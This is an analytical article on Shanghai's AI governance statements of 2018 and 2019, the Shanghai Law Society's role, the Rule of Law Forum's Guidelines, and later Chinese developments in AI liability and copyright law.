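# Ji Weidong, the Rule of Law Forum of Shanghai's World AI Conference, and the Shanghai Initiative on AI safety

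## The World AI Conference, Shanghai's legal bodies and the AI principles of 2018 and 2019

The Shanghai Initiative for the Safe Development of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能安全发展上海倡议), or Shanghai Initiative, is a brief statement of principles on how people should build, use and supervise AI. Industry experts and academics announced it on 18 September 2018 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, and a new committee of experts in the city issued an initiative of the same name on 2 July 2019. The Shanghai Law Society leads the conference's legal forum, which has issued its own documents with similar titles. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is among the legal scholars who have written on the questions these texts raise. The texts date from a period of about two years in which Chinese government bodies, research institutes and industry groups published one set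 of AI principles after another.

### The conference and its statements

The first World AI Conference opened on 17 September 2018 and ran for three days. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), seven state bodies sponsored it: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the Shanghai city government. It was mostly a trade and science fair. The organisers expected more than 200 AI companies and experts from nearly 40 countries and regions. Wang Jiayi and Shen Zhushi (2018) reported in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* that the conference's innovation contest had more than 500 start-up teams.

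The economy and informatization commission, the city department in charge of industrial policy, does much of the preparation for the conference. Its notice *The Commission mobilization meeting for 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference was convened* (2019) records a meeting on 29 July 2019 at which Zhang Ying, a vice-chairman, went through the arrangements. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) records that Zhang, by then the commission's director and a deputy secretary-general of the city government, presented the 2025 conference to journalists, with officials from the foreign ministry and two economic ministries also taking part.

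The conference was a trade fair, but its official sponsors wanted more from it than sales. At the opening, Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary, read out a letter from President Xi Jinping. Xi listed law, security, employment, ethics and governance as fields where AI raised new questions, and asked the participants to exchange ideas and "gather consensus". *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) reports that Vice-Premier Liu He called for research across borders on the ethical and legal side. Publishing an initiative is an easy and visible way to show that a gathering has agreed on something. The Shanghai Initiative came out the day after the letter was read, so its drafters had almost certainly started earlier, and the letter probably did not prompt them. The letter is better evidence that the organisers already shared an agenda with the central government.

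Other cities did much the same. In Tianjin, the organisers of the World Intelligence Congress held a forum on AI and law on 16 May 2019. They promised in the World Intelligence Congress's *Thematic Forum* (2019) that the forum would "reach the Tianjin Consensus", which suggests that they had settled on the consensus, or at least on its name, before the discussion began. Shanghai has kept up the practice on a larger scale. In July 2024 the city published the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July, the same dates as a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Chen wrote the essay *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026) on the occasion of the meeting.

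### The Shanghai Law Society

The legal side of the conference began in 2018 as a seminar on AI and the rule of law. The Shanghai Law Society led the seminar, according to Cui (2020) in *The High-Level Seminar on AI and Rule of Law*. The co-sponsors included the economy and informatization commission, the company iFlytek, a publishing house and the law journal *Oriental Law*.

In the accounts of the Shanghai Law Society (上海市法学会) for 2024, its officers describe it as a "people's organisation" under the leadership of the Communist Party. It is also the city's academic association for law and a part of the "political-legal front", the Party's term for the courts, prosecutors, police and the bodies around them. It is not a professional body that licenses lawyers and answers to its members, as the name "law society" may suggest to English-speaking readers. It has an office, a research department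 and a membership department. All of its income in 2024, 15.9 million yuan, came from the public budget.

The Law Society sits under the Political and Legal Affairs Commission of the Shanghai Party committee (中共上海市委政法委员会), the Party organ that directs legal and policing work in the city. The commission's 2026 budget (上海市2026年市级部门预算) covers two units, the commission itself and the Society. The Society's share is about 17.1 million yuan, including 900,000 for *Oriental Law*, 850,000 for academic meetings and legal forums, and 500,000 for research on legislation. The Society's own Party group approves these projects.

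The same arrangement holds across the country. The charter that the China Law Society (中国法学会, 2019) adopted in March 2019 applies to law societies at every level. It places each local society under the Party committee of its own city or province, with guidance from the society above it, and requires it to have a Party group. The charter also provides that law societies run their activities independently, within the law and the charter, and gives them the task of advising on national and local legislation and helping to draft it. A law society therefore has a regular way to bring its ideas to the legislature, but it has no power to make law. A text from its forum comes from people inside the Party-led legal system, so a reader can fairly assume that nothing in it conflicts with official policy, but not that the city government has adopted it.

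### What an "initiative" or a "guideline" is in law

Lawyers call principles, guidelines and pledges "soft law" when they state expectations that no court will enforce. The Shanghai texts are soft law, whichever of two Chinese words appears in the title.

The word for "initiative", *changyi* (倡议), means a proposal or call for others to act in a certain way. The Chinese state uses it in the same sense. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议), which the official account 网信中国 carried in October 2023, opens its list of proposals with the words "we call for", and each item sets out what governments or developers ought to do. A "guideline", *daoze* (导则), takes any force it has from the body that issues it, and a conference forum has no authority to bind anyone. The term sounds firmer than *changyi* because its second character means "rule".

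Party and government offices also use standard names for their own official documents. *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, reproduced by the CECC, a US commission on China, gives these documents "specific effect" and sorts them into fifteen main types, from resolutions, decisions and orders to letters and minutes. Neither *changyi* nor *daoze* is on the list. Their absence is only supporting evidence, because the list covers office documents and also omits statutes.

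No legislature voted on the texts of 2018 and 2019, but in September 2022 the Standing Committee of the Shanghai People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted a law, the *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). AGORA's database entry for the law, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), gives 1 October as the date of enactment and classes the text as the act of a local government body.

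### Chinese AI principles from 2017 to 2019

The national background to the Shanghai texts was the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Wu, Huang and Gong begin their survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), with the plan and emphasize its requirement that the country manage AI as both a technical and a social matter. The plan is not a statute, but it carries the most weight of the documents discussed here because it gives instructions to ministries and local governments. Its goals for 2025 included a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks.

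Most of the principles that followed came out within a few weeks in 2019. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) appeared on 25 May. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the release. The fifteen principles are grouped under research and development, use, and governance, and one of them encourages research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The drafters offered them "as an initiative". Tsinghua University, Peking University, several national research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day, which put those institutions' reputations behind the text but created no legal duty. The Beijing Academy was close to government. Its director, Huang Tiejun, told a conference that it worked under a Beijing city scheme for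 supporting new research institutions, Huanqiu (环球网) reported. Huang also co-wrote the 2020 survey, so on this point the survey is an insider's account.

In May 2019 the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance circulated a draft pledge on self-discipline for companies. DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) gives its eighteen articles in English. Some are fairly concrete. Signatories would make sure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, and would carry out ethical reviews. The closing articles are much weaker. Signatories promise to obey laws that already bind them, and the alliance encourages companies and others to accept "society's supervision". The alliance keeps the right to revise and interpret the pledge. The draft has no penalty for a company that breaks the pledge and no procedure for complaints. Anyone who cites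 it as a commitment by Chinese industry ought to mention that it was still a draft for comment.

On 17 June 2019, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the science ministry had set up that year, published eight Governance Principles, the most official of the 2019 texts. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates them as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, secure/safe and controllable, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. A ministry's committee has more authority than a research institute or a trade body, and a company would be unwise to ignore it, but these principles are not regulations. For instance, the committee calls for an "accountability mechanism" without saying who should build it, by when,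 or what would happen to someone it held responsible.

In the Chinese original of the fifth principle, the expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) calls for the capacity to assess and control AI safety (人工智能安全评估和管控能力). Nine months earlier, in the *Wenhui Daily* report on the Shanghai law seminar, Wang had attributed the same phrase to the experts there. Both groups probably took it from the State Council's 2017 plan, which lists it among the goals for 2025. The repetition therefore suggests that the Shanghai lawyers were following national policy, and is not evidence that they shaped it.

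### *Anquan*: safety and security in one word

DigiChina's version of the fifth principle uses "secure/safe" because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In English, safety is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, while security is about attackers, thieves and threats to the state. Often only the context shows which the Chinese writer means, and translators handle this differently. DigiChina's preamble to the eight principles calls for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", while the version from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), refers only to safety. Wang Yan (2018), in the commentary *构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类*, quotes a phrase from Xi's letter as 共护安全, roughly "protect *anquan* together". The city's English version translates it as "keep security", and *China Daily* as "maintain security".

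Chinese researchers distinguish safety from security when they write in English. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for security for data, safety for the environment in which a system operates, and both safety and security for the system itself. Wu and colleagues likewise report "security and privacy" and "safety and reliability" as separate themes in AI principles from around the world.

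Differences in English translation have made one Shanghai document look like two. He's *Security paramount in AI field* (2018) called the September 2018 text the "Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development". When the new expert committee issued its initiative in July 2019, the economy commission's notice, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), called it the "Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai". The Chinese title was the same. The English word "security" is also a poor guide to what a text covers. In the translation of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (2019), "security risk" covers software that fails by itself as well as software that a hacker attacks. Readers looking for Chinese views on AI safety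 will miss much of the material if they skip every title with "security" in it.

### Four Shanghai texts

Four texts from 2018 and 2019 are easy to confuse. Two came out on consecutive days at the same conference, and two different groups each issued a text titled the Shanghai Initiative.

| Date | Issuer | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2018 | Participants in the security dialogue at the 2018 World AI Conference | Shanghai Initiative for the Safe Development of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能安全发展上海倡议) |
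| 19 September 2018 | Seminar on AI and the rule of law at the 2018 World AI Conference | Shanghai Initiative on AI and Building the Future Rule of Law (人工智能与未来法治构建上海倡议) |
| 2 July 2019 | Shanghai AI Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee | Shanghai Initiative for the Safe Development of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能安全发展上海倡议) |
| 30 August 2019 | Security Summit and Rule of Law Forum of the 2019 World AI Conference | AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (人工智能安全与法治导则) |

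## The Shanghai Initiative, issued in 2018 and again in 2019

### The conference release of 18 September 2018

The Shanghai Initiative first appeared on the second day of the 2018 World AI Conference, at a panel discussion themed 关注智能安全 守护人类未来, roughly "attend to the safety of intelligent systems, protect humanity's future". He Wei of *China Daily* attributed the text to industry experts and academicians. Shen, writing in *Wenhui Daily* two days after the event, attributed it to people from the industry. Neither reporter named an author or listed signatories.

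Shen relayed a point from the text, in which the participants wrote that they could see some of AI's hidden dangers, but that working out how to deal with them would take continued thought and effort. This frank admission fits a statement that sets out many aims but few methods for achieving them.

He Wei reported more of the content and quoted two people. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, took President Xi's letter to the conference as a sign that China welcomed cooperation against misuse. Yang Peng, a security manager at the internet company Tencent, described using algorithms to catch fraud and wanted countries to coordinate their technical standards and responses. Both were commenting on the occasion, and He Wei did not report that either helped write the text or that Tencent signed it.

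Most of Shen's article is about the problems that the panel discussed, which are separate from the Initiative's text. One was data, which machine learning needs in huge amounts. A system can combine fragments that look unrelated into a picture of one person's habits and character, and can defeat anonymisation by inferring whose records it has. The article's example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained data on masses of American Facebook users. Shen also raised the possibility that internet giants would mine private data to overcharge regular customers.

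Opaque algorithms were another problem. A company can refuse to disclose its algorithm as a trade secret, most people cannot follow the code even if it is published, and some systems are so complex that their own programmers cannot explain a particular decision. This makes liability hard to settle. When a machine injures someone, its owner seems responsible, but the software developer shaped what the machine did, and Shen left open which of them should pay.

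The article's last topic is jobs. The conservative view is that governments should slow AI down in labour-intensive industries until new kinds of work appear. The objection is that a country that does so will fall behind its rivals. The progressive view is that nobody can prevent the job losses, so governments should share out the new wealth and guarantee everyone a decent income. The Initiative has principles corresponding to the article's concerns about privacy, opaque algorithms and liability, but employment does not appear in any of the headings.

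### The committee release of 2 July 2019

The second release was more official. The Security Expert Committee issued the text at its founding meeting. Wu Jincheng, chairman of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, presided. He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became the committee's director, and Jiang Changjun, president of Donghua University, became deputy director. Officials from the national internet regulator and the city's planning and science departments attended, as did Shi Weidong, a vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society.

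The committee grew out of the Shanghai AI Strategic Advisory Expert Committee. Its members come from universities, research institutes and companies, and a cybersecurity research institute in the city runs its secretariat. Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, told the meeting that the new body should work on long-term planning, the evaluation of major projects, security practice in important fields and frontier research. These are advisory tasks, and the commission mentioned no power to inspect a company or stop a product. The committee's first project was a worldwide call for papers and case studies on AI security, with the results due at that year's conference.

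The commission described the Initiative as a declaration from Shanghai "to the whole country and the world". City officials chaired the meeting and spoke at it, but the text was issued by an advisory committee, which cannot adopt policy for the city. *Shanghai moves to beef up online security*, a report on the English-language Shanghai news site SHINE, therefore overstates the Initiative's official status by calling it a "government initiative".

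In its notice, the commission called the Initiative the committee's first such document and did not mention that a text with the same title had come out nine months earlier. The notice and the press reports contain only summaries, so they don't show whether the committee changed the wording. Of the eight headings the commission listed in 2019, five (facing the future, clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms and peaceful use) already appear in He Wei's 2018 report. The other three (people first, transparent supervision and open cooperation) may also have been in the 2018 text but left out of the short news story. The committee most likely adopted the 2018 text, perhaps with some editing.

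### The eight principles

Under "facing the future", the 2018 drafters wanted AI practitioners to provide "risk assessment and security oversight" for critical processes such as machines' self-improvement (making themselves or their successors more capable) and self-replication (making working copies of themselves). Few statements of the time covered these processes. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles and found that most did not cover artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. They cited the call for great caution about self-improving systems in the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. The Shanghai drafters may have known that text.

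He Wei reported no definition of either process, no assessor, and no consequence if an assessment went badly. The missing definition matters most, because "self-improvement" could mean software that tunes its own settings during training, which was ordinary engineering in 2018, or software that designs a stronger successor, which was then a distant prospect. The question had become practical by late 2026, because AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

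The commission's notice gives only the heading for "people first", translated there as "people-oriented". The commission added that the Initiative as a whole starts from "protecting the future of human beings", which is a purpose and doesn't assign anyone a task. The heading alone does not show whether the drafters meant human control over machines, human welfare or both.

The principle of clear responsibilities is more concrete. The 2018 Shanghai Initiative called for a mechanism, based on laws and ethical norms, for determining and sharing responsibility for AI security, with different arrangements for different uses. Since companies cannot write laws, part of this request must be meant for legislators. But the press summaries contain no rule for dividing responsibility between a system's owner and its developer, the question Shen's article had left open.

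The two releases have similar privacy principles. He Wei's 2018 report says the initiative requires that AI not undermine users' privacy and data security, and SHINE's 2019 report says AI must not develop at the expense of users' privacy. The 2019 report adds a request for stronger data protection law in AI applications, so this principle also concerns both developers and legislators. Shi of the Law Society told SHINE that privacy and data regulation were of great concern in a city of more than 24 million people. Neither report mentions consent, how long a company may keep data, or data the government collects.

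Under the "Fair algorithms" principle, developers should make an algorithm's motives clear and its workings interpretable, so that neither the algorithm nor the dataset has unfair effects. The drafters seem to have thought that explaining algorithms would help make them fair. Explanation does help, because an outsider can hardly challenge a decision that nobody can explain. But a lender could explain its scoring system fully and still use it to turn down one group of applicants unfairly. To apply the principle, a developer would need to know which groups to compare and how large a difference counts as unfair, and SHINE reported no such test.

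The heading "transparent supervision" could mean that companies should make their systems transparent to a supervisor, which would put a burden on developers, or that supervisors should work in the open, which would put the burden on the government. The commission did not explain the heading, but the panel's worries about opaque algorithms in 2018 make the first reading more likely.

"Peaceful use" is the principle the committee can do least to put into practice, because only governments and their armed forces could act on it, and a city's expert committee has no say over them. In 2018 the drafters called for efforts to prevent the abuse of military AI from threatening global peace and stability, and in 2019 the committee asked for prudence in military use. Neither version rules out military AI, and neither summary defines "abuse" or "prudence".

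Under "open cooperation", the committee wanted worldwide standards, because incompatible technologies and policies could create security risks. This is a reasonable technical concern, and Yang of Tencent had made a similar suggestion in 2018. The request is presumably addressed to governments and standards bodies, but SHINE did not specify which organisation should write the standards or what information countries should share.

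### Comparison with the national Governance Principles

The science ministry's expert committee had published its eight principles fifteen days before the Shanghai meeting. They can be compared with the Shanghai Initiative using DigiChina's translation, although the comparison is between the full text of the principles and summaries of the initiative.

| Shanghai Initiative | Closest national principle | Main difference |
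|---|---|---|
| Facing the future | Agile governance | The national committee asks for research on risks from more advanced AI, without mentioning self-improvement or self-replication |
| People first | Harmony and friendliness | The national committee mentions human rights and common well-being |
| Clear responsibilities | Shared responsibility | The national committee lists developers, users and beneficiaries, and wants notice of possible risks |
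| Privacy protection | Respect privacy | The national committee asks for ways to give and withdraw authorisation for data use |
| Fair algorithms | Fairness and justice | The national committee adds equality of opportunity |
| Transparent supervision | Secure/safe and controllable | The national committee treats transparency as a property of AI systems |
| Peaceful use | None | The national committee prohibits "abuse and malicious application" in general, without mentioning military use |
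| Open cooperation | Open collaboration | The national committee adds respect for each country's own approach |
| None | Inclusivity and sharing | Only the national committee covers the environment, regional gaps and data monopolies |

The commission wrote that the Initiative absorbed the consensus on AI security "at home and abroad", and by July 2019 the national principles were part of that consensus. But He Wei had already reported the Initiative's five headings in September 2018, so the national principles cannot be their source. It would also be hard to show that Shanghai influenced the ministry's committee, because most of these ideas were widely shared by then. Zeng and colleagues sorted the principles they collected into ten topics, including privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and collaboration. Most of the Shanghai headings fit one of these topics, and peaceful use is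 the clearest exception.

### Reception

The Initiative got some press coverage on each occasion and little attention afterwards. Zeng and colleagues finished their collection in December 2018, three months after the first release, and did not include the Initiative. They worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, so language cannot be the reason. They limited the collection to principles that an organisation had set out item by item, so they may have judged that the Initiative did not qualify, or they may never have come across it. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) has a timeline of AI principles and related events from June 2018 to May 2019, which lists IBM's guide for designers from September 2018 but not the Shanghai Initiative from the same month.

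Neither the commission nor the press reports name a company that adopted the Initiative. Later Chinese commitments show what adoption might have looked like. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the release of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, the framework builds on commitments that the national AI industry alliance published in December 2024, and the institute planned to work with the signatory companies through disclosure and testing. Those commitments are also voluntary, but outsiders can at least ask a signatory what it has done.

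The commission returned to the Initiative once, in its December 2021 five-year plan for Shanghai's AI industry. It counted the Initiative and the Security Expert Committee among the city's achievements in AI governance between 2016 and 2020. It did not specify which release it meant, and it grouped the Initiative with a blue book on AI and law under the word "reports". A page later it listed the short supply of regulations, standards and supervision among the industry's remaining weaknesses, so it evidently did not think the Initiative had filled that gap.

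### The 2022 regulation and the 2024 Declaration

None of the 72 articles in the Chinese text of Shanghai's 2022 regulation on the AI industry cites the Initiative. The legislators did cite policy they relied on, defining AI technology by reference to the State Council's 2017 plan. They also gave a legal basis to the strategic advisory committee from which the Security Expert Committee had grown, and created a new expert committee on AI ethics, but the regulation does not mention the Security Expert Committee itself.

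The resemblances are in the content. Article 4 lists "people first" among its guiding principles. Article 65 provides for a list of high-risk products and services, which must pass a compliance review, while lower-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Article 67 forbids providing AI products that violate privacy or discriminate against users by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or religion. It also forbids algorithmic price discrimination, one of the worries in Shen's article. The official translation of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) has companies only "encouraged" to submit evaluation reports on algorithms that affect the public interest and to explain those algorithms in terms the public can understand.

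The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 resembles the Initiative even more loosely. In the text that the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published, the participants agree to protect personal information, to develop AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and to strengthen accountability. They also want the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, and they promise to act together against disinformation and the criminal use of AI. The Declaration does not mention the Initiative, military AI or self-improving machines.

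### Do such statements matter?

One argument for them is that they help prepare for legislation. Experts can agree on a principle before anyone knows how to write the rule, and legislators can use it when they are ready. The Shanghai dates fit this account, with a statement in 2018, a second release in 2019 and a regulation in 2022. So does the presence at the 2019 meeting of a vice-president of the Law Society, whose work includes advising on local legislation. The commission's five-year plan also mentions the Initiative in the same paragraph as the city's early work on an AI law.

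Critics argue that principles without duties change little. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world, describes China's principles as so far lacking legal enforceability and policy implications, like guidelines elsewhere. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European guidelines, notes that the European ones require AI to be fair, while the Chinese ones call for eliminating prejudice "as much as possible", which gives a direction but sets no limit. A developer who has made some progress can always claim to comply with such a principle.

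The critics have the better case on the Shanghai evidence. No document traces any article of the regulation to the Initiative, and the content they share has more obvious sources. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, had already prohibited unreasonable price discrimination by automated decision-making. The regulation's text sets no penalties even for violating its prohibitions.

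The regulation includes none of the Initiative's least common ideas. It has no provision on military use or self-replication, and its closest provision to self-improvement is Article 41, which supports companies that develop and promote "machine self-learning systems" (机器自我学习系统). The legislators probably meant ordinary machine learning, but they required no special risk assessment for these systems.

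## The Rule of Law Forum and its documents from 2018 to 2026

### The seminar of 19 September 2018

The forum's first meeting was a seminar at the Shanghai Science Hall on the last day of the 2018 conference. Wang reported in *Wenhui Daily* that more than 250 people from the law, public institutions and business attended, and that a vice-mayor, Gong Dao'an, spoke. The Shanghai Law Society led the seminar, and Cui lists many partners, including the city's science and technology association, a judicial think tank society, a research centre on judicial reform under a Tsinghua institute in Zhejiang, and the Beijing software firm Uxsino. Another co-sponsor, iFlytek, sells AI products, so at least one organiser had a commercial interest in the rules under discussion.

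The participants released the 2018 Rule of Law Initiative at this seminar. Wang reported its title but none of its provisions, and named no drafter or signatory. The experts Wang paraphrased said that new technology needs law to guide it, so China should quickly draw up laws, ethical norms and policies for AI, and that the technology can also help improve the legal system. These points fit the title, and the Initiative probably made the same ones, but they come from the discussion and are not a summary of the text.

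Shanghai's courts have since applied the second idea widely. By November 2026 they had built more than 1,100 digital applications, according to Fei Quan of China National Radio (2026) in *以良法善治 护航智能向善*, a report on a legal forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. An assistant for civil and commercial cases had cut the time judges spend reading files by over 30 per cent, and judges adopted more than 70 per cent of the documents it drafted. Shanghai's High Court co-hosted the forum. The figures cover speed and uptake but don't show whether the judgments got better.

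### The 2019 Guidelines

The 2019 Guidelines are much better documented. Guangming Wang, the website of a Party newspaper, published them on 30 August 2019 as a picture inside an article about the conference. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated the whole text in January 2020. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference is listed as the author, and no individual drafter is identified. Two of the conference's meetings are listed as signatories at the end, the Rule of Law Forum and a security summit whose Chinese name (高端对话) means "high-level dialogue". The panel that announced the Shanghai Initiative in 2018 had the same label. The Guidelines therefore seem to be a joint product of the two meetings that had issued separate statements a year earlier.

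The drafters planned to take up a few key issues each year. For 2019 they chose algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability, and for each they listed risks and then legal responses.

On algorithms, the document warns of technical flaws that make a system fail or leave it open to attack, designers who build in their own biases, and opaque "black box" algorithms, which could lead to a loss of control over the technology. It calls for tests of important AI applications, a legal requirement that developers design explainable systems, and the "continuous calibration" of an algorithm's logic with human values, which is close to what AI safety researchers call alignment. The explainability requirement is harder to reconcile with the document's own statement that developers were finding full explanation increasingly difficult.

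They also called for "transparent supervision" of algorithms, which is one of the eight headings of the Shanghai Initiative. They described a system in which governments regulate AI products and services, companies and the industry set up their own systems of supervision, and the two sides work together. If the Initiative's drafters meant the same thing, the heading put duties on both government and business.

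The data risks cover theft or tampering, poor quality, and the loss of privacy, which had also worried the 2018 security panel. The drafters wanted stricter legislation and enforcement, with different levels of protection for different uses of AI. They also wanted public bodies and companies to share more data, and the AI industry to be able to acquire it more cheaply. These aims can conflict, since sharing data creates more places from which it can leak, and the drafters did not rank the aims. Their proposal to support AI methods that learn from smaller data sets would ease the conflict.

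The part on intellectual property is mostly about protecting companies. Copyright in software covers the code as written, so a competitor can write different code that does the same job. A patent can cover the method itself, but getting one is slow and the standard is high. The drafters therefore proposed wider patent protection for algorithms and faster examination. They also wanted the law to settle who owns data. For literary and artistic works made with AI, they proposed protecting those that pass the Copyright Law's test of originality and examining how they were created to decide who holds the rights. Although the title includes the word *anquan* (safety or security), little of this part is about either in the ordinary sense.

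A full part of the document covers employment. The drafters expected AI to replace some professional jobs as well as routine ones, schools to fail to prepare people for the new jobs, and a minority of companies to receive the gains. Their proposals draw on both sides of the debate that *Wenhui Daily* had described in 2018. Officials would assess and supervise the replacement of workers to keep it "orderly", which is a mild version of the conservative wish to slow AI down. The government would also redistribute income, as the progressives wanted, and expand training. The drafters did not specify what pace of replacement would be too fast, or what officials could do about a company that replaced its staff anyway.

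The forum also had an offshoot for students, the Youth Forum on Rule of Law, which issued another document with a similar name on the same day. The Shanghai Law Society and the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law sponsored the event for nearly 300 students. Northwest University of Political Science and Law reported in *Vice-President Qi Si and others were invited to attend the Youth Forum* (2019) that the participants launched a Youth Responsibility Initiative in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Institutions also signed an agreement there for an alliance on AI law research.

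### Who pays when a delivery robot injures a pedestrian

The Guidelines are most specific on liability. In "this age of weak artificial intelligence", an AI product is a tool and cannot be a legal entity, so its designers, producers, operators and users are responsible for what it does. If a delivery robot ran into a pedestrian, who lost 100,000 yuan in medical bills and wages, each of them would pay according to fault.

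If the cause is a design fault, the designer pays, along with anyone else who shares the blame. For example, if the software failed to recognise people in wheelchairs and the delivery company kept the robot on the street after a complaint, a judge might put 80 per cent of the fault on the designer and 20 per cent on the delivery company, and order them to pay 80,000 and 20,000 yuan respectively.

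If a hacker took over the robot and steered it into the pedestrian, the hacker pays under the Guidelines. This is fair, but the pedestrian may get nothing, because the hacker may be abroad, penniless or impossible to find. The Guidelines do not name anyone else to pay in that case. A court could still consider whether the company was at fault, for instance because it knew about the security hole and did not fix it. But the Guidelines do not explain whether the hacker's liability replaces the company's or adds to it.

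If the cause is a hazard that nobody could have predicted when the robot was developed, nobody is at fault. For such cases, the drafters proposed spreading the loss through "mechanisms such as insurance". They did not settle who would buy the insurance or whether it would be compulsory. Until somebody sets up such a scheme, the pedestrian bears the 100,000 yuan loss. After the first accident the hazard is foreseeable, so a company that learns of it and leaves its other robots unchanged is at fault the next time.

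The fault rule is weaker in one respect than the law already in force in 2019. Under China's Tort Liability Law, a person hurt by a defective product could claim from the producer without proving carelessness. The Civil Code, which replaced that law in 2021, kept this no-fault rule. This matters with AI because an injured pedestrian has little chance of showing which engineer made which mistake inside a system the engineers cannot explain. The drafters may have meant the fault rule only for dividing the compensation among the companies afterwards, which would remove the conflict, but they did not write that. The Guidelines do add to existing law on unforeseeable hazards. China's Product Quality Law excuses a producer if science could not have detected the defect when the product went on sale, so insurance would help a victim who could not claim under that law.

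The rule that AI is a tool is easier to defend. A robot has no money, so a company that could blame its robot would avoid paying damages. But calling something a tool only settles who can be sued. It does not follow that they should pay only when they are at fault, since the law often holds people liable for dangerous things they own or sell, however careful they were. The drafters' reason for the rule is also fragile, because they tied it to "weak" AI. They listed harm by systems with "self-learning" and "self-awareness" among future problems and offered no rule for it, but self-learning was already common in 2019. A robot that adjusts its behaviour after delivery may do something that neither its designer nor its operator chose, which makes it hard to find anyone at fault.

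### Liability and copyright in Chinese law since 2019

Courts and legislators have continued to treat AI as a thing rather than a person. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules for judging AI disputes, an opinion that guides the lower courts. Fei reported that it sets standards on personal rights, liability for autonomous driving and the division of copyright.

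Legal scholars now give better reasons for the tool rule than the drafters of 2019 did. Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University in Beijing, told a conference that a legal subject need not be human. Pan argued that the law recognises subjects in order to settle who is responsible, and that responsibility has no necessary connection with intelligence. Cao Jingrui (2026) covered the talk for the *Beijing News* in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* and reported Pan's conclusion that legal status for AI is premature and that lawmakers should treat it as an object, under product liability and rules graded by risk. This argument does not depend on AI being weak, so greater capability alone would not refute it.

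Li Shuguang, the law dean at Tianjin University, takes a different view of the technology, saying in September 2026 that AI is no longer just a tool for processing information because it increasingly acts in the real world. Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, reported that Li wanted a basic law on AI and a system of identity, authorisation, records and controls for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. None of this requires making AI a legal person. Li and Pan could both be right. Good records would make Pan's product liability easier to apply, because a log of what the robot detected and did would give the injured pedestrian the evidence they lack.

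Company representatives at the Wuzhen forum proposed another principle, that responsibility should follow authorisation. A user authorises an agent, the agent calls on a platform's services, and each is responsible for its own part. This suits shopping, where every party has agreed to something. It is less useful for accidents, because an injured pedestrian never authorised anyone, and when many companies are involved, each can blame another.

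Courts have reached different results on copyright in AI-generated pictures. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture that a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings showed enough intellectual effort. In 2025 a court in Guilin held that pictures made by typing prompts into AI software were not works, according to the August 2025 issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly *人工智能月刊*. Later that year Shanghai courts gave their first rulings on copyright infringement by a large AI model and on copyright in prompts, according to the monthly's October issue. The 2019 drafters' proposal to examine how each work came about is compatible with both the Beijing and the Guilin results, so the parties could not have used it to predict who would win.

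Judges were still working on these questions in October 2026, after the Supreme People's Court had issued its opinion. Wang Yingge (2026) reported in *上海：以法治引领人工智能产业创新发展* that Shanghai's High Court brought together more than 50 judges, officials and scholars to discuss when AI output infringes copyright, the legal problems of training data, and platform liability.

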